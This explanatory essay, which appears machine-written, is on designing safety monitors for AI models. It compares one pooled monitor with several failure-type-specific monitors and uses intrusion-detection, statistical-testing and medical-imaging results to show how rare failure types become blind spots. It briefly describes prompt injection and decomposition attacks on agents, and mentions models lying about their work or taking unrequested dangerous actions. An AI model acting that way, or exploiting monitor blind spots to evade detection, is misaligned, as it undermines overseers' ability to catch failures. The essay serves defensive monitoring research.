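# One safety monitor for many kinds of failure, and the rare kinds it misses

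## The terms, and the argument that one monitor misses rare failures

A safety monitor is a system that scores an AI model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states to flag failures. A failure might be a user extracting instructions for a weapon, a model lying about its work, or an agent (a model that acts through software tools) obeying an order that a stranger hid in an email. Companies run monitors because a model's safety training does not stop every failure. They usually want to catch many kinds of failure, some much rarer than others, and can train either a single monitor for all of them or a narrower monitor for each kind. The choice matters because a single monitor could do well on average while missing most failures of a rare kind, and rare failures can be as dangerous as common ones.

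Monitors take several forms. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Developers also commonly use a general language model as a monitor by prompting it with a question, such as whether the user wants help with a cyberattack. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) studies an option in between, where developers fine-tune (train further) one model on several classification tasks and give each task its own prompt.

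### From a score to an alarm

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) splits a monitor into three parts: the portion of the record it reads, the moments at which it reads, and a function that turns what it reads into a suspicion score. The paper's monitors score an agent's transcript from 1 to 10 as the agent works. When the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen, the monitor raises an alarm and, in deployment, blocks the run.

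Two rates describe the performance of a monitor that flags every case whose score $s$ is at least a threshold $t$. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of real failures that it flags, $P(s \geq t \mid \text{failure})$. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, $P(s \geq t \mid \text{harmless})$. Lowering the threshold raises both. Someone has to review the alarms, so the operator sets a false-alarm budget, the highest false-positive rate they will accept, and looks for the monitor that catches the most failures within it. Pramod and colleagues use a budget of 10%.

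AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a monitor ranks positive cases above negative ones across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves through its whole range. The area under it equals the chance of picking out the positive case from a random pair of one positive and one negative (Eng, 2005, *Receiver operator characteristic analysis primer*). A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch few failures at the threshold in use, so Martin and Roger also report a variant that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

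### Failure types and three meanings of pooling

A failure type is a group of failures that share a cause or an outward form, such as one kind of lie or one family of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training). A type is rare if it makes up a small share of the failures in the training data or in use. A pooled monitor is a single monitor trained to flag several types, and a typed monitor is one trained or prompted to flag a single type. An operator with several typed monitors can apply a union rule, which raises an alarm when any of them does, or use a router, a first-stage model that decides which typed monitors examine a case. A blind spot is a failure type that a monitor catches far less often than average at the threshold in use.

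"Pooling" can mean any of three design choices, and evidence against one need not count against the others. Builders can pool the label, so that every training example is marked only "failure" or "harmless"; the parameters, so that one model learns all the types; or the decision, so that one score and one threshold apply to every case. A deception probe with a single "deceptive" label usually pools all three. The multi-task classifiers that Martin and Roger train share parameters across tasks, but the prompts keep the labels separate, and an operator could give each prompt its own threshold.

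### The 1999 intrusion-detection contest

This pattern is older than language models. In 1999 the data-mining conference KDD held a contest to build a classifier that separates attacks on a computer network from legitimate connections. According to the UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, MIT's Lincoln Labs simulated the network of a US Air Force base, attacked it, and turned seven weeks of traffic into about five million training records, one per connection.

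*A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) defines the four categories that the attacks fell into. A denial-of-service attack overloads a machine so that legitimate users cannot reach it. Probing gathers information about a network to get around its security. In a user-to-root attack, someone with an ordinary account gains full administrative control. In a remote-to-local attack, an outsider with no account on a machine gains user access to it.

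*Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* (Elkan, 1999) includes the full confusion matrix for Bernhard Pfahringer's entry, which won out of 24. A confusion matrix counts how many records of each true category the classifier put in each predicted category. Readers can use the matrix to calculate how often the classifier named the right category. They can also calculate how often it flagged an attack as any kind of attack, which a security team would care about more.

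| Category | Share of training data | Share of test data | Correct category | Flagged as some attack | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 79.24% | 73.90% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 25.8% |
| Probing | 0.83% | 1.34% | 83.3% | 87.7% | 2.5% |
| User-to-root | 0.01% | 0.07% | 13.2% | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Remote-to-local | 0.23% | 5.20% | 8.4% | 10.3% | 70.8% |
| All attacks | 80.3% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 100% |

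As an alarm, then, the winner flagged 229,931 of 250,436 attacks, or 91.8%, and raised false alarms on 331 of 60,593 normal connections, or 0.55%. That looks like a good monitor. But it flagged only 1,662 of 16,189 remote-to-local attacks, and these supplied 14,527 of its 20,505 misses while making up about 6% of the attacks. Had it missed every single one of them, its overall rate would still have been 91.1%. An average that gives each of the four categories equal weight comes to 55.5%. (Macro F1, a common score in content moderation, averages over categories in this equal-weight way. F1 itself combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct.)

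Repetition inflates the headline figure further. When Tavallaee and colleagues removed duplicate records from the test set, 250,436 attacks shrank to 29,378 distinct ones.

Pfahringer's classifier was trained with the type labels, but this did not prevent the gap. The gap also remained even though the contest's penalty was 4 points for calling a remote-to-local attack normal and only 2 for calling a denial-of-service attack normal.

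### Other reasons why a monitor misses a type

The numbers in the table have several possible explanations, so they don't prove that pooling makes a monitor worse at detecting rare types of failure.

Class imbalance describes how many examples of each kind are in the data, while a blind spot is a kind of failure that a monitor misses. A monitor can still catch a kind that is rare in its training data. Probing attacks were under 1% of the training data and the winner still flagged 87.7% of them, so low numbers alone do not explain the poor result on remote-to-local attacks.

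Label errors can also produce a gap. If annotators mark a type of failure as harmless in the training data, the monitor learns to pass it. If the errors are in the test set, the measured gap may not exist. In the contest, Ramesh Agarwal and Mahesh Joshi found faulty labels in the test data before the results came out, and the organisers scored every entry against corrected labels. Elkan reports that the fault did not affect the training data.

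A monitor can also fail on data unlike its training data, and this badly confounds the contest's results. Remote-to-local attacks rose from 0.23% of the training data to 5.20% of the test data, and the organisers deliberately included 14 attack types in the test data that were absent from the training data. *Detecting Known and Novel Network Intrusions* (Bouzida and Cuppens, 2006) counts 7,741 records of one of these new attacks, 48% of all the remote-to-local records in the test set. In that attack, an intruder who had already guessed a router's management password, which was the factory default, used it to watch the router's activity. The intruder's requests look the same as an administrator's in the 41 features of a connection record.

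Bouzida and Cuppens checked this by training a decision tree on the test data itself, and it still misclassified 5,562 of the 7,741. When the features don't distinguish two kinds of case, no arrangement of monitors, pooled or typed, can tell them apart.

That caveat is large, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. With all 7,741 records left out, the winner still flagged at most 1,662 of the remaining 8,448, or under 20%. Bouzida and Cuppens changed their decision tree so that records matching none of its rules went into a class called "new" instead of defaulting to normal. This cut the share of user-to-root attacks passed as normal from 82.9% to 21.9%. It barely changed the figure for remote-to-local attacks, the other rare category, so the trouble there lay mostly in the data.

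Showing that pooling itself is to blame would require comparing a pooled monitor with a typed monitor, using the same records of the rare type and the same false-positive rate. Elkan reports no such comparison. It would also have raised the question of how narrow the types should be. *Intensive Preprocessing of KDD Cup 99 for Network Intrusion Classification* (2018) lists the training records by individual attack, and 1,020 of the 1,126 remote-to-local records come from one attack, warezclient. A typed monitor for remote-to-local attacks would therefore have been trained mostly on warezclient records. So a typed monitor can also suffer from hidden stratification, where good average performance on a labelled class conceals poor performance on an unlabelled subgroup.

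### The argument against pooling

The case that a pooled monitor will miss rare types, and that typed monitors would miss fewer, has five premises.

1. Failure types differ in what gives them away. Denial-of-service and probing attacks open many connections in a short time, so traffic counts expose them. Remote-to-local and user-to-root attacks normally use one connection and hide in the data that it carries, as the UCI KDD Archive explains, so a monitor needs other features, such as the number of failed logins.

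2. Training weights types by frequency. A learner normally minimises its average loss, $L(\theta) = \sum_k p_k L_k(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $p_k$ is the share of records that belong to type $k$, and $L_k$ is the average loss on that type. With the contest's shares, a small improvement on every denial-of-service record lowers the total about 345 times as much as the same improvement on every remote-to-local record. Duplicates made this worse: removing them cut the attack records in the full training set by 93% and the normal records by only 16%. Tavallaee and colleagues conclude that the repetition biases learners towards frequent attacks.

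3. A single label lets the learner skip type-specific features. Denial-of-service attacks were 98.7% of the training attacks. A classifier that only had to say "attack" or "normal" could have reached nearly that recall in training from traffic counts, without any use of failed logins.

4. One threshold serves all types. The operator sets it by the scores of harmless cases and the false-alarm budget. If a rare type tends to get middling scores, most of it falls below the line, even where the monitor ranks it above nearly everything harmless.

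5. Types compete inside one model. They share a limited set of parameters, and an update that improves detection of a common type can worsen detection of a rare one. The name for this is interference: training on one failure type worsens detection of another.

The rest of the argument depends on the first premise. If all types of failure showed the same signs, the monitor could learn all it needed to detect the rare types from examples of the common ones, and neither differences in frequency nor a shared label would do much harm.

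The remaining premises describe separate causes, and most of these can be addressed without separate monitors. A builder can give rare records more weight in training to offset their low numbers. Training on type labels, which the contest supplied, pushes the model to use features it could ignore if it were trained on a single label. One model can also output a score for each type, each with its own threshold. Only competition over shared parameters is a reason to use separate models, and a larger model may ease even that. Someone who accepts all five premises could still reasonably keep a single model and change how they train it.

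### The argument for pooling

Defenders of pooling argue that the same scarcity is a reason to use one monitor. A typed monitor for a rare type has very little to train on. The contest's smaller training set held 52 user-to-root records, each with 41 features, and it held four records of one remote-to-local attack and two of another. A classifier trained on so few examples will learn incidental details, such as the time of day or the particular machine, and then miss the next case. The pooled monitor learns less from each rare record but does not depend on those records alone.

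A single monitor for many kinds of failure relies on transfer, where training on one failure type improves detection of another. For example, Martin and Roger trained language models to recognise conversations in which a user seeks help with cyberattacks, then tested whether the models could tell when an AI agent had taken a dangerous action that nobody requested. The cyber training alone produced 75% of the improvement that training on the agent task would have produced. Adding cyber data to a small set of agent transcripts kept helping even at fourteen cyber examples for every agent example, although someone worried about frequency would expect performance on the agent task to suffer at that ratio. The size of the benefit depended on how similar the two tasks were.

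Bouzida and Cuppens found something similar in intrusion detection. They tested their system on flooding tools from 2000 and on the Slammer worm of 2003, none of which existed when Lincoln Labs recorded the training traffic. The system correctly classified them as denial-of-service attacks because their traffic had the same form as the denial-of-service traffic in the training data. Narrow monitors, each built for one known flooding tool, might well have missed them.

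A defender can also dispute the premise that different types of failure have different signs, since the signs depend on where the monitor looks. Pramod and colleagues compared two threats to AI agents that look quite different. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation fell to an AUROC of 0.52 on injections, about the level of guessing. Monitors that judged the agent's own actions scored 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.99 on injections. Both threats end with the agent doing something harmful, so a single monitor that watches for harmful actions can detect both. The monitors were ready-made or prompted models that had not been trained on a pool of attacks, so the result is evidence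 on whether a common signal exists but leaves open whether training on a pool would find it.

The two arguments are compatible and favor different designs under different conditions. Roughly, a typed monitor is limited by having few examples, a problem that shrinks as examples of the rare type accumulate. A pooled monitor is limited by having to compromise between types, and more data on the common types does not fix this. Rarity worsens both problems, so it cannot settle the choice by itself. The better design depends on how much the rare type has in common with the others and how many examples of it the builder can get.

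The second of these has changed since 1999. A failure that is rare in use no longer has to be rare in the training data, because language models can write examples of it. Martin and Roger worked with 50,000 synthetic conversations about cyber harm and another 50,000 about chemical harm. When builders can describe a type of failure well enough to generate many examples, scarcity is a much weaker objection, and the case for training on all types together has to rest on transfer.

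## Dividing one false-alarm budget among unequal failure types

The disagreement over pooling is partly about scarce data and partly about arithmetic. To isolate the arithmetic, suppose we already know how often harmless cases and each type of failure produce every possible reading. We then only have to choose which readings should raise an alarm without exceeding the false-alarm budget.

### The best possible pooled monitor

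Here $x$ is everything the monitor reads about a case, $p_0(x)$ is the density of $x$ among harmless cases, and $p_i(x)$ is its density among failures of type $i$. Each type has a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1. The aim is to maximize the weighted recall, $\sum_i w_i P_i(\text{flag})$, while keeping the false-alarm rate, $P_0(\text{flag})$, at the budget $\alpha$. If the weights are the types' shares of all failures, weighted recall equals overall recall.

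Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, solved this for a null hypothesis (here, that the case is harmless) and one alternative. The best test flags a reading when it is sufficiently more probable under the alternative than under the null. Several failure types become one alternative if we mix their densities into $\bar p(x) = \sum_i w_i p_i(x)$. The best pooled monitor therefore flags a case when

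$$\sum_i w_i \frac{p_i(x)}{p_0(x)} > c,$$

where the constant $c$ is just high enough to keep false alarms within the budget.

To prove this, let $R$ be the set of readings that this rule flags, and let $S$ be the set that another rule flags at the same false-positive rate. Because the rates are equal, the part of $R$ outside $S$ and the part of $S$ outside $R$ are equally probable among harmless cases. But $\bar p > c\,p_0$ throughout the first part, and $\bar p \le c\,p_0$ throughout the second. So $R$ contains at least as much of the weighted failures as $S$.

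A union of typed monitors is one of these rivals, because it also flags a set of readings. No union can beat the ideal pooled monitor on that monitor's own weighted objective. If a real pooled monitor does worse than a union on this objective, either its model class cannot express the best rule or its training failed to find it. If it does well on the objective but still misses a rare type, the cause is the weights rather than pooling itself.

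But the lemma guarantees nothing about how recall is spread across the types. Neyman and Pearson point out that the best region for detecting one alternative need not be the best for another. When no single region is best for every alternative, they call a region that serves the whole set "essentially one of compromise".

### Two types with separate signs

In a simple example, two measurements, $x_A$ and $x_B$, are independent and normally distributed among harmless cases, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A type A failure raises the mean of $x_A$ by 3 and does not affect $x_B$. A type B failure raises the mean of $x_B$ by 3 and does not affect $x_A$. Type A accounts for 99% of failures, and the false-alarm budget is 1%.

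*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) gives a formula for recall at a fixed false-positive rate when scores are normally distributed. With equal spreads, recall is $\Phi(\delta - z_\alpha)$, where $\delta$ is the shift in standard deviations, $z_\alpha$ is the cutoff that a share $\alpha$ of harmless cases exceed, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With a 1% budget the cutoff is 2.326, so a monitor that uses only $x_A$ catches $\Phi(3 - 2.326) = \Phi(0.674)$, or 75%, of type A failures.

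| Monitor, at a 1% false-positive rate | Recall on A | Recall on B | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal pooled, weighted by frequency | 75% | 21% | 74% |
| Linear probe, weighted by frequency | 75% | 1% | 74% |
| Linear probe, equal weights | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Two typed monitors at 0.5% each | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Ideal pooled, each B ten times as harmful | 74% | 46% | 74% |
| Ideal pooled, equal weights | 67% | 67% | 67% |

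The ideal frequency-weighted monitor flags a case when $0.99\,e^{3x_A-4.5} + 0.01\,e^{3x_B-4.5}$ exceeds a constant. One exponential is usually much larger than the other, so the monitor behaves almost like two separate alarms, one for type A that goes off when $x_A$ passes about 2.33 and one for type B that goes off when $x_B$ passes about 3.86. The cutoffs differ by $\ln(99)/3$, or about 1.53, entirely because of the weights. The type A alarm uses more than 99% of the false-alarm budget.

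A difference-of-means probe scores cases along the line from the average harmless reading to the average failure reading. That line runs 2.97 units along $x_A$ and 0.03 along $x_B$, so a type B failure moves the score by only 0.03 standard deviations. The probe catches 1.1% of type B failures, barely more than its false-positive rate. Someone who looked only at the overall figures would not notice the problem, because the probe's AUROC over all failures is 0.98 and its overall recall is 74.2%, compared with 74.4% for the ideal monitor.

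Reweighting fixes only part of this. A linear probe that gives the types equal weight catches 42% of each, and no other weighted sum of the two measurements does better on both. The remaining gap, from 42% to 67%, exists because the probe is linear. A straight boundary that flags cases where either measurement is high also flags many harmless cases where both are slightly high. A small nonlinear model could express the rule, though training might not find it.

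Each typed monitor gets half the false-alarm budget, which raises its cutoff to 2.576, so it catches 66% of failures of its own type. Stray alarms from the other monitor raise this to 67%. Per 10,000 failures, the two monitors together catch about 46 more type B failures than the ideal frequency-weighted monitor, but about 820 fewer type A failures. Recall on the rare type triples, while average recall falls by 8 percentage points.

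### Weighting by harm instead of frequency

The union catches 46 more type B failures than the frequency-weighted monitor but 820 fewer type A failures, so it is better if missing a type B failure does more than about 18 times the harm of missing a type A failure. Neyman and Pearson left the judgment of which error is worse to the investigator. They compared it to asking whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, which depends on the punishment and on the danger that released criminals pose.

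The same likelihood-ratio rule minimises the expected harm from missed failures if each type's weight is proportional to its frequency times the harm of one miss. If a missed B is ten times as harmful as a missed A, recall on B rises from 21% to 46% and recall on A drops by one percentage point, so the monitor misses about four more type A failures for each extra type B failure it catches. If a missed B is 99 times as harmful, its greater harm offsets its rarity, the weights are equal, and the ideal pooled monitor catches 67% of each type. The two typed monitors come within a tenth of a percentage point of that.

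Moderate harm weights may change little when one failure type is extremely common. In the 1999 intrusion-detection contest, missing a remote-to-local attack carried a doubled penalty, but frequency times penalty was still about 172 times as high for denial-of-service attacks.

Builders often can't quantify harm, and Neyman and Pearson had a similar worry about prior probabilities. They accepted that exact priors could in theory select a best compromise, but doubted the value of using vague ones in a test. One alternative is to maximise recall on whichever type the monitor catches least often. Spjøtvoll (1971), in *Tests maximizing minimum power*, derived the tests that do this when the test must also name the type. The test multiplies each type's density by a constant $k_i$, raises an alarm if the largest product exceeds $p_0$, and names the type with that product. Equal constants maximise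 average recall across the types, but maximising the lowest recall usually requires constants that make the recalls equal.

Spjøtvoll's rule is a union of monitors, one for each failure type, each with its own threshold on a likelihood ratio. So if an alarm counts only when it identifies the right type, a well-tuned union is optimal. The pooled rule has an advantage only when a correct alarm with the wrong label, or no label, is as good as one with the right label.

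Maximising the minimum recall can greatly reduce recall on the other types when one type is hard to detect. Suppose type B shifts its measurement by only 1.5 standard deviations. Two typed monitors with half the budget each would catch 67% of A and 15% of B. Equalising recall takes nearly the whole budget for B and leaves recall at about 20% on both types, a loss of 46 points for A and a gain of about 6 for B.

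Useful work on unequal splits comes from genetics, where a genome scan runs up to a million tests under a single error budget. In *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, Roeder and Wasserman (2009) multiply each test's equal share of the budget by a weight, with the weights averaging 1. For normally distributed scores, average recall is highest when the cutoff for a type with shift $\xi$ is $\xi/2 + c/\xi$, where $c$ is the same for all types. In the example with shifts of 3 and 1.5, this rule gives type A about two-thirds of the budget but raises average recall over the two types by only about 0.4 percentage points compared with an even split.

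That insensitivity is typical. Roeder and Wasserman show that giving a few tests large weights, while keeping the rest near 1, gains a lot if the guess behind the weights is right and loses little if it is wrong. Similarly, in the original two-type example, typed monitors that allot 0.9% false alarms to A and 0.1% to B catch 74% of A failures and 47% of B failures, almost the same as the ideal pooled monitor when B is ten times as harmful. A builder with only a rough idea of the harms can therefore protect a rare type with little loss elsewhere, if that type has a clear sign of its own.

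### Many types, and signals spread thin

If the example has ten equally common types, each of which shifts its own measurement by 3 standard deviations, frequency gives no type an advantage, but the choice of model matters even more. A probe that adds up the ten measurements with equal weight combines each failure's signal with noise from all ten, so the total shifts by only $3/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.95 standard deviations, and recall is 8%. Adding up the squares of the measurements raises recall to 26%. Ten typed monitors, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, have a cutoff of 3.090. Each catches 46% of failures of its own type, or 47% counting stray alarms from the other monitors.

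Now suppose that one failure raises all ten measurements by 0.95 each. The equal-weight sum shifts by 3 standard deviations and catches 75% of such failures. The ten typed monitors catch only 15%, because a shift of 0.95 is usually too small to push any measurement past its cutoff. An operator who splits the budget is assuming that failures strongly affect a few measurements.

Statisticians describe this as a choice between directed tests, which check for a specified kind of departure from the null, and omnibus tests, which check for any departure. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares the sum of squares across $p$ measurements with the maximum, which amounts to a union rule. If only one measurement has shifted, the shift must be of order $p^{1/4}$ to be detected with the sum of squares, but only about $\sqrt{2\log p}$ with the maximum.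 For 10,000 measurements, those expressions equal 10 and about 4.3.

The advantage disappears when enough measurements shift together. In the limit of large $p$, the sum of squares is essentially optimal if roughly $\sqrt{p}$ or more of them shift, while the maximum is optimal if about $p^{1/4}$ or fewer do. For 10,000 measurements, these thresholds are about 100 and 10. Between them, neither method is optimal, but higher criticism, which compares the number of measurements above each level with the number expected by chance, does well. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* traces the idea to John Tukey's 1976 class notes and shows that it works without advance knowledge of how many measurements shift or how far.

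These results are for large numbers of measurements, but simulations show the same pattern with ten. In *An omnibus test for the global null hypothesis* (2017), when only one of ten tests had a real effect, a combined test designed for either few or many real effects had nearly 20 percentage points more power (statisticians' term for recall) than Fisher's method, which adds up evidence from all the tests. Fisher's method was slightly better when many effects were real. An operator can also run a sum and a maximum together and combine their results, as *Asymptotic Independence of the Quadratic form and Maximum of Independent Random Variables* (2022) does. This makes sense when the operator doesn't know whether the next failure will leave one strong sign or several weak ones.

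Janssen (2000) proved in *Global power functions of goodness of fit tests* that any test's total recall across independent directions is limited. If we subtract the false-positive rate $\alpha$ from the recall in each direction, square the differences and add them up, the total is at most $\alpha(1-\alpha)(e^{K^2}-1)$ for shifts of up to $K$ standard deviations. With a shift of 3 and a 1% false-positive budget, the bound is about 80. Ten failure types at 75% recall would total only about 5.5, so the limit has no effect on a short list of types. With 10,000 types, it caps average recall at about 10%. Typed monitors sharing the budget equally would catch about 5%.

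Knowing the directions in advance lets a monitor detect much smaller shifts. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, found that tests built for the worst case over $d$ dimensions need a shift that grows as $d^{1/4}$, much faster than the $\sqrt{2\log p}$ needed for a list of $p$ known signs.

### The theory behind the union rule

The union rule has a formal counterpart in statistics, later named the union-intersection principle, which Roy (1953) introduced in *On a Heuristic Method of Test Construction*. A complicated null hypothesis is treated as the intersection of many simple ones, and its alternative as the union of their alternatives, so a test can reject the whole null when any component test rejects its own part. Roy called the approach heuristic and did not prove that it beats the likelihood-ratio method. He gave a lower bound on its power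 but considered the bound much too crude in general.

The union-intersection principle can produce pooled designs as well as typed ones. For example, a test of whether two groups have the same average on many measurements can have one component for every direction in which the averages could differ. *The linear stochastic order and directed inference for multivariate ordered distributions* (2013) explains that the union over all those directions is Hotelling's $T^2$, a standard test that pools all the measurements into one number. Olkin and Tomsky (1981), in *A New Class of Multivariate Tests Based on the Union-Intersection Principle*, extended the idea to derive other standard tests, including Wilks' criterion, a likelihood-ratio test. A union does better on rare types only when its members correspond to a short list of plausible failures and have false-alarm budgets to match.

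### When every type moves the same measurement

Suppose instead that all failure types raise the same measurement, perhaps by different amounts. Every ratio $p_i/p_0$ then rises with that measurement, and so does any weighted sum of them. The weights therefore don't affect the choice of test, and one threshold is best for every type. This is a case of the Karlin-Rubin theorem, which McGill University's lecture notes on hypothesis testing state for any family of distributions whose likelihood ratio rises with one measurement. Neyman and Pearson had already noted that in such cases even knowing exactly how common each alternative is could not improve the test.

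The types must also move the measurement in the same direction. If type A raises it by 3 and an equally common type B lowers it by 3, the average measurement is the same for failures and harmless cases. A difference-of-means probe then can't separate failures from harmless cases, although a rule that flags both extremes would work well.

When the types do share a sign, splitting gains nothing, and it thins the training data. Suppose a failure shifts 1,000 measurements by a combined 3 standard deviations, and the builder must estimate the direction of the shift by averaging $n$ examples. (Harmless cases are plentiful, so their average is known, and the noise in each measurement is independent.) The estimate picks up noise from every measurement, which cuts the effective shift to about

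$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + d/n}},$$

with $\delta = 3$ and $d = 1{,}000$. A pooled monitor with 1,000 examples keeps an effective shift of 2.85 and catches 70% of failures. A typed monitor for a rare type with 10 examples keeps only 0.86 and catches 7%, even with the whole 1% budget to itself. Extra examples of the common types close this gap completely if the direction is the same. If the directions are unrelated, the rare type's own examples are all the builder has to go on.

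### How overlapping false alarms change the cost

The typed monitors in the Gaussian examples raised false alarms independently, so each one added to the total. If $k$ monitors each flag a share $a$ of harmless cases independently, the union flags $1-(1-a)^k$. Ten monitors at 1% would together flag 9.6% of harmless cases, nearly ten times the budget. If all ten raised false alarms on the same cases, the union would flag only 1%. The total is highest when no two monitors flag the same harmless case, which gives $ka$, or 10%.

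The recall lost by combining monitors depends on how much their false alarms overlap. With ten monitors and a total false-alarm budget of 1%, each can run at 0.1% if their false alarms never overlap and at 1% if they fully coincide. If a type of failure raises its monitor's average score by 3 standard deviations, the monitor catches 46% of those failures at the 0.1% rate and 75% at the 1% rate. Monitors that all react to the same odd but harmless cases, such as fiction about crime, would therefore lose relatively little recall when combined.

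Correlation between monitors' scores reduces their combined false-alarm rate less than one might expect. If two monitors each flag 1% of harmless cases and their scores are independent, together they flag 1.99%. If the scores are normally distributed, the combined rate is 1.87% at a correlation of 0.5 and still 1.46% at 0.9. Only the most extreme scores trigger alarms, and two monitors can give broadly similar scores while ranking different harmless cases as the most suspicious.

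Dividing the budget by the number of monitors therefore keeps false alarms within the budget but leaves some of it unused. An operator can use the rest by running all the monitors on the same harmless cases, counting how many cases set off at least one alarm, and lowering the thresholds until that count reaches the budget. This takes a lot of harmless data, because a monitor limited to 0.1% raises only about ten false alarms in 10,000 harmless cases, and chance typically moves that count by about three either way.

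## What training on a single label teaches about rare types

In the calculations so far, we assumed that we knew how often each type of failure produces each reading. A real monitor has to learn this from labelled examples. When the only labels are "failure" and "harmless", it can fail to learn the signs of a rare type even if its model could easily represent them.

### How a common sign crowds out the others

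Monitors with two labels usually train on cross-entropy loss. If the monitor gives a real failure probability $p$ of being a failure, that example adds $-\ln p$ to the loss, and its gradient raises the monitor's logit in proportion to $1-p$.

Suppose 99% of the training failures are type A and 1% are type B. At the start, with $p$ at 0.5 for every case, type A supplies 99% of the gradient from failures, so the monitor learns A's sign first. Later, the monitor might give type A failures a $p$ of 0.99 while still giving type B failures 0.05. Each B then adds 3.0 to the loss and each A only 0.01, so B accounts for 75% of the remaining loss on failures. Rarity by itself only delays learning. With enough capacity and training, the monitor should eventually learn type B, although with very few examples it may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common.

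A shortcut can stop the monitor from learning a rare type's sign at all. Suppose every type B failure in the training data also shows type A's sign. The monitor then scores these cases at 0.99 too, and each one changes the monitor only a fiftieth as much as it did at the start, so training does almost nothing to teach it B's own sign. The problem appears in use, when the monitor misses a type B failure that lacks type A's sign.

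*Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a training set where every cat has visible whiskers and no dog does. A network that only has to separate cats from dogs can score 100% in training using whiskers alone, and will then misclassify a cat without visible whiskers. If it also has to name the breed, it has to use ears and tails too. So the types most at risk from a single label are those that resemble the common types in training but not in use.

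### A theorem about common and rare features

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui et al., 2024) proves a version of this for a small neural network. It compares coarse labels, which name only the class ("cat"), with fine labels, which name the subclass ("Persian cat").

In their data model, each input consists of $P$ patches, like the tiles of an image. There are two classes with $k$ subclasses each. The subclasses of a class share one common feature, and each also has its own. Features are equally strong, perpendicular directions in a $d$-dimensional space. In an easy example, about as many patches contain the common feature as the subclass feature, and the rest are pure noise. A hard example has the subclass feature but noise in place of the common one, plus distractions such as faint traces of the opposite class.

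In a monitor, one class would be "failure" and its subclasses would be failure types. Perhaps most jailbreaks use a manipulative tone, and one type also hides the request in a code. An encoded request in a neutral tone would be a hard example.

The network has one layer of neurons, and its output for class $c$ adds up their responses to every patch:

$$F_c(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \max\left(0,\ \langle w_{c,r}, x_p\rangle + b_{c,r}\right).$$

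Hong and colleagues train it from scratch on easy examples only, once with coarse labels and once with fine ones. To get a coarse answer from the fine-label network, they take the highest subclass score within each class. The results hold as $d$ grows:

- With coarse labels, the error rate on easy test examples shrinks towards zero. On hard ones it stays above a fixed level, even if training continues for any time polynomial in $d$. This requires $k$ to be at least a power of $\log d$.
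- With fine labels, the error rate shrinks towards zero on both, provided $k$ is at most $d^{0.4}$.

The proof tracks the neurons that respond to each feature. Random initialisation gives every feature about the same number of neurons, but the common feature appears about $k$ times as often as any one subclass feature, so the response to it grows about $k$ times as fast. Once that response reaches the order of $\log d$, the loss is nearly zero and learning fades. By then the response to a subclass feature is only of order $\log(d)/k$, too weak to outweigh the distractions. With fine labels, the common feature and the subclass feature appear equally often in the examples for each label, so the responses to both grow at the same pace.

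Taking the highest subclass score amounts to a union rule inside one model, so the theorem supports separate labels without requiring separate monitors. The theorem does not address interference between types, because each output in this network has its own neurons and the types don't compete for them.

The analysis makes the strong assumptions that the labels contain no errors, the subclasses are equally common, and the training data includes no hard examples. Hong and colleagues say that this last assumption exaggerates the effect. They expect much of the problem to remain when there are a few hard examples, since a network may overfit before it learns the rarer features, but they don't prove it. Real failure types are also far from equally common. The counting argument suggests that a type's own feature grows in proportion to its share of failures, so the feature for a type that makes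 up 1% of failures would grow less than the feature for one of twenty equally common types, but this is an extrapolation.

### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Radiology had already produced real examples of the pattern. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined subsets within the broad labels used to train X-ray classifiers and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important ones.

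They measured this in three ways. In schema completion, an expert lists the subclasses in advance and labels the test set with them, which works only for subclasses the expert thinks of. In error auditing, someone reads through the classifier's mistakes looking for a pattern. This can reveal unexpected subclasses but may miss one with few cases. In algorithmic measurement, an algorithm clusters the cases and compares error rates between clusters. This depends on the subclasses being separable in the features the algorithm uses.

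| Task and measure | Subclass | Share of cases | Result on subclass | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture, recall | Subtle | 6% | 90.0% | 98.1% |
| Hip fracture, recall | Cervical | 13% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| Collapsed lung, AUROC | No chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Collapsed lung, AUROC | Chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Abnormal limb X-ray, AUROC | Degenerative disease | 43% | 0.76 | 0.91 |
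| Abnormal limb X-ray, AUROC | Metal hardware | 11% | 0.98 | 0.91 |

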